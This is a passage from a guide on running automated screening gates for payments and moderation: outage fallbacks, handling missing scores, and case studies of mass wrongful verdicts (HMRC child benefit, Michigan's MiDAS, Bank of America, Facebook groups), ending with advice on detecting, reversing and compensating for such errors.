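For payments, the cost rule favours letting most through during an outage. The gate that screens a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, would leave about 41,700 unscreened in an hour's outage, including 42 frauds. Passing them all costs about €4,200 at €100 per fraud, while blocking them all costs about €208,000 at €5 per honest customer. Thieves would have to attempt more than 2,000 frauds in that hour before blocking them all became cheaper. They might manage that if they noticed a long outage, which is a reason to limit attempts per card. At this base rate, the cost rule favours blocking only payments above about €5,000,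 so a simple fallback is to pass small payments and hold very large ones.

An outage leaves a backlog. If a gate receives 1,000 posts an hour and can check 1,200, a three-hour outage leaves 3,000 posts waiting, and clearing them takes another 15 hours because new posts keep arriving. The operator should decide beforehand which items to check first.

### How card networks stand in for a bank

When a customer pays by card, the bank that issued the card normally approves or declines the payment. If the bank's system is unreachable, the card network decides instead, which the industry calls stand-in processing. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* explains that every bank on Visa's network has this backup and sets its own rules for it. Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing* describes a basic service that fails closed, declining a payment if the bank doesn't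 answer in time, and an enhanced one that can also approve payments that meet the bank's criteria. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* also provide for accumulative limits. A cap on the total per card keeps a thief from making many small purchases that would each pass.

Banks tend to set these rules too cautiously. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports an approval rate of 67 per cent during stand-in processing, compared with 93 per cent when banks decide for themselves. Visa counts 101 million outage transactions a year, so at those rates the rules would cause about 26 million extra declines. In February 2019, a large Canadian processor was unreachable for eight hours, and all 600,000 of its payments failed.

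One weakness of the old rules is that they treat all cards with the same issuer prefix alike, whatever the customer's history. Since October 2020, Visa has offered a model trained on six months of payments to predict what each bank would have decided. Most declines are for reasons other than fraud, such as an insufficient balance, so it is not a fraud model. Its decisions match the banks' more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 93 per cent if it approved every payment. Visa also reports that during one European bank's outage, approvals rose by more than 20 per cent for in-person payments and 30 per cent for others, but it gives no fraud losses for the additional approvals.

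Any fallback needs testing too. An operator can run it in shadow mode alongside the gate, then switch the gate off for a few minutes at a quiet hour to see whether the fallback takes over.

### Recording a missing score as missing

A system should never treat a missing score as zero. In Cloudflare's 2025 outage, zero scores led to real visitors being blocked, but on Coinbase's scale, where high scores mean fraud, a zero would let fraudulent transactions through.

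The mistake is easy to make. JavaScript, a common programming language, converts the empty value "null" to zero in this kind of comparison, so a missing score can count as less than 30. The gate's rules should first check whether a score exists, and send the item to the fallback if it doesn't. The log should record why the score is missing, such as a timeout, and an alarm should go off when missing scores become common.

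Missing inputs are harder to spot, because the model still returns a score. Suppose a fraud model uses the number of earlier payments on a card. If the database behind that number fails and returns zero, every regular customer looks new and risky. The operator should list the model's essential inputs and treat the score as missing when any of them is missing.

### When a supplier changes or withdraws the model

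Many operators rent their model from another company, which can change it or shut it down. For example, Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, will stay active only until 31 December 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

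Users have had most of a year to prepare, but not everyone saw the notice on the website. One operator reported on the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, that they noticed the closure only while switching off the Perspective plugin. Discourse was contacting its customers, and the advice on the forum was to use a general language model instead.

A forum that does nothing will presumably get errors from January. If its software treats an error as "not toxic", its gate will fail open permanently, and the moderators may notice only that their queue is shorter.

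A replacement also needs a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. The easiest way to find it is to run both models on the same comments while the old one still works. Operators who can't finish in December should at least save Perspective's scores for a few thousand past comments, along with moderators' judgements of those comments.

A supplier can also change a model without withdrawing it. Operators should ask for a fixed version and a minimum notice period in the contract, and rerun their test cases before accepting an update. For an important gate, they should keep a second supplier's model tested and ready, even if it is somewhat worse.

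### The UK's child benefit suspensions, 2025

Wrong verdicts on a large scale can do more harm than an outage. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but some never tell HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a successful 2024 trial to find them. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, compared claimants with airline passenger records and gave HMRC a list of those who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff then checked tax records and removed about one in eight, who had a current UK job. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants, and 61 per cent of them proved ineligible.

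Three things changed before the wider rollout in August 2025. HMRC dropped the early job check because experienced staff weren't available and it thought the check too complicated for temporary staff. For trips to most European countries, it sent claimants a 14-page form with 73 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same, so nobody had looked further.

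By late October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The records included people who had booked a flight but never taken it, and missed those who came home by ferry, train or across the Irish border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that Sharna Vincent's family had cancelled a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of illness. HMRC's letter arrived two years later, so a search of the previous 12 months could not have found that trip.

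HMRC opened at most 431 cases a week until mid-September, then as many as 5,240. Calls from affected claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 1,131 two weeks later. HMRC noticed the problem around mid-October, as journalists and MPs began to raise it, and stopped opening cases at the end of the month. Stopping at the end of the first week with more than 1,000 calls would have avoided about 14,200 suspensions.

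More cases always bring more calls, so the number of calls alone proved little. But a late job check cleared 22 per cent of the suspended claimants, so checking 100 of them in September would probably have found about 20 with a current UK job.

The repair was fairly quick. HMRC automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November and let other parents confirm their eligibility by phone. It had settled 93 per cent of the eligible cases by the end of December and backdated the payments.

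Early figures made the error look even worse than it was. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported in January that HMRC had found just under 5 per cent of the claimants non-compliant, with 5,600 cases still open. In a September letter to MPs, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), put the final non-compliant share at 39 per cent, or about 9,300 people, while 14,400 were eligible. Eligible parents had replied quickly, and HMRC left the cases of people who never replied until last. Any operator who estimates a mass error from the first cases it reopens risks the same bias. The final figure isn't exact either, since confirming by phone probably made it easier for some ineligible people to pass.

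### Michigan's MiDAS, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $52 million computer system, in October 2013. It looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, applied fixed rules to them, and accused people of fraud without human review. According to the University of Michigan (2024), MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people and had an error rate of up to 93 per cent.

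The agency's fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. This was a strong warning, but an agency that hopes to catch more fraud can easily mistake such a jump for success. The agency could have discovered the mistake only by reading a sample of the cases.

Automatic verdicts stopped in August 2015, after almost two years, but compensating the victims took far longer. The state argued in court against paying damages until its Supreme Court ruled for the victims in the summer of 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022). The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that final approval took another 15 months and that about 3,200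 people had joined the class, roughly 8 per cent of those wrongly accused. The number was small partly because of the cut-off date. According to the AI Incident Database, claimants qualified only if the state had seized their wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015.

### Bank of America's fraud filter, 2020 to 2021

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 US states. Reports of unauthorised transactions surged in the summer of 2020. Until 28 September, the bank investigated such reports, for example by viewing footage from cash machines. It then began running them through a "fraud filter" with three fixed indicators instead. If a report met any of these, the bank rejected it and froze the account. A customer who reported a theft could lose access to the rest of their benefits.

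The *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found that the bank wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports based on the filter's result alone. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. An internal presentation that September shows that the bank knew the risk. It acknowledged that establishing fraud would require a detailed review of each account, and called this "unmanageable" at such volumes.

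From 4 October to 2 December, a software fault caused the filter to flag accounts without freezing them. The bank could have used this accidental shadow test to check whether the flagged customers were honest. Instead, it froze most of the accounts around 17 December. It had also applied the filter retroactively to more than 11,000 Californian reports that it had already investigated and paid, and had taken the money back.

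Customers found it very hard to undo a freeze. Some rejection notices in California did not mention the freeze, and the bank generally sent people to the state agency to prove their identity. In August, that agency had resolved 1 per cent of its incoming calls. In March 2021 the bank switched to a block that customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself. It stopped relying solely on the filter on 8 June, more than eight months after launch.

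The regulator fined the bank $100 million in July 2022. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports a separate $125 million fine from the banking regulator and estimated redress of hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Facebook groups, June 2025

In June 2025, Facebook suspended groups about parenting, pets, Pokémon and other harmless subjects. Social Media Today cites reports that thousands of groups were affected. According to BBC News' *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem*, a group of more than 680,000 people who share jokes about bugs received a notice about "dangerous organizations or individuals". Meta admitted a "technical error" but denied a wider problem.

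Many groups returned quickly. One about AI, with 3.5 million members, was restored within hours, and Meta told other administrators to expect theirs back within 48 hours. But ChiswickW4's *Meta Apologises as Brentford TV's Suspension Lifted* (2025) describes suspensions of *Brentford TV*, a local group in London, from 30 May. Meta lifted two of these suspensions but quickly reimposed them, and apologised only in July.

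Meta has not published how many groups were affected or why. Users blamed AI, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* states this as fact, but Meta never confirmed it.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | How it reached verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Time until the operator stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC | Data matching, then a decision by staff | About 14,400 claimants | Three months |
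| MiDAS | Fixed rules, no person | About 40,000 people | Almost two years |
| Bank of America | Three fixed indicators, no person | About 188,000 reports | Over eight months |
| Facebook groups | Not disclosed | Reportedly thousands of groups | Days for many, a month for at least one |

Three of these cases involved rules or data matching, and the Facebook case may have involved a trained model, so none is a confirmed failure of machine learning. Even without AI, a gate can harm people on this scale if it acts quickly on weak evidence and nobody checks the results.

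HMRC and Bank of America also had better evidence but stopped looking at it. HMRC had the tax records, and the bank had its own transaction records and cameras. HMRC's case also shows that having a person in the process isn't enough, since its staff decided on each suspension without the record that would have shown them the mistake.

Trained models make such errors harder to trace. An engineer can run one database query to find everyone who met the bank's second indicator. But a model combines many inputs, so the engineer has to run the old cases through a working version of the model and see which verdicts change. The cause can also be unclear at first. The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* reports that Meta first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting, and named the AI tool only a day later.

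### Stopping the harm

The repair starts with an alarm on the number of blocks. The payment gate in the earlier examples blocks about 240 payments an hour, so an alarm at 500 would rarely go off by chance. The operator should also count blocks separately for each rule, because a rule that normally suspends five groups a day could suspend 200 without much changing the total. When the alarm goes off, someone should read a sample of the new blocks straight away. A few checks on the incoming data also help. HMRC would have seen that its file of travel records covered five years if it had looked at the oldest date.

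If the blocks look wrong, the person on call uses a switch that stops penalties but keeps the gate scoring and logging. This puts the gate back into shadow mode, so engineers can still study the fault and test a repair on live items. New items follow the plan for outages. The switch must also stop penalties that are already scheduled, such as letters, fines and account closures. The on-call person shouldn't need a manager's permission, because stopping penalties unnecessarily for an hour usually does much less harm than another day of mass suspensions. During a real attack, stopping all penalties may do more harm than continuing them, so it helps if the switch can stop one rule at a time.

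Next, engineers restore the last working version of the model, its instructions, the rules, the threshold and the data settings together, since any of them may have caused the fault. HMRC's last good version was its 2024 procedure, including the experienced staff who checked tax records. MiDAS had no good version to restore, so the only fallback was people. An operator that dismisses all its reviewers after automating doesn't have that fallback.

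### What each logged verdict must contain

Returning to a good version protects new cases but does nothing for people the gate has already blocked. To find them, the operator needs a record of every verdict, including passes, because a faulty version may have let bad items through as well. Each record should contain:

- the item, the account and the exact time
- the inputs as they were at that moment, since a customer's address or history may have changed by the time anyone looks
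- the score, or the reason it is missing
- the versions of the model, rules, threshold and data source
- the verdict, the rule behind it, and whether a person saw it
- everything that followed, such as a freeze, a strike, a letter, a debt or a report to another organisation
- any later appeal or reversal, with its date.

With these records, an engineer can list every account that version 41 suspended between Monday and Thursday, and see what each one lost. HMRC lacked some of this information and couldn't tell the National Audit Office how many claimants had received the 14-page form, or how long eligible families had waited on average for their payments to resume.

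The records contain personal data, so the operator can't keep them forever, but it should keep them for at least as long as people can complain or claim compensation.

### Deciding again, telling people and paying

The operator should reopen every case on the list without waiting for appeals. Bank of America let its 11,000 credit reversals stand until at least December 2021 unless the customer asked for reconsideration, and many people never ask.

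Suppose a gate suspends 10,000 accounts during a fault, instead of the usual 2,000. Engineers run all 10,000 through the last good version, which suspends 1,900 of them. The operator restores the other 8,100 immediately, and people check a random 200 of these to confirm that few are dangerous. Reviewers then check the remaining 1,900, starting with the account holders who stand to lose most, such as people who live on the money in the account.

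Restoring an account means undoing everything that followed from the verdict, including lost access, fees, strikes and reports to other organisations.

The operator also has to prevent the same wrong verdict from recurring. *Meta mayhem*, by the consumer organisation Which?, describes how Facebook repeatedly threatened a group that warns its 42,000 members about scams. Meta lifted the threat in January, March and April 2025 after Which? contacted its press office, then suspended the group for three days in October. Meta said that both software and human reviewers can misread posts that warn about fraud. A note on the group's record requiring a specialist to approve any further penalty of this kind might have prevented the later mistakes.

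The operator should notify everyone affected, including those who never complained. In the notice, it should identify the decision, admit the mistake, list what it has restored and explain how to report remaining losses. The notice has to reach people who can't log in, so a message inside the suspended account isn't enough.

Compensation works badly when people have to claim it. HMRC offered it to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, out of about 14,400 eligible claimants. The US order against Bank of America is a better model. The bank had to repay the disputed transactions it had wrongly rejected, add a lump sum for the harm of being locked out, and let people with larger losses apply to an independent administrator. It also had to look for customers who no longer held a card, and couldn't make them give up their right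 to sue.

An automatic lump sum needn't be expensive. Paying £20 to each of the 14,400 eligible claimants would have cost HMRC £288,000, about half a per cent of the £60 million it estimates the exercise saved.
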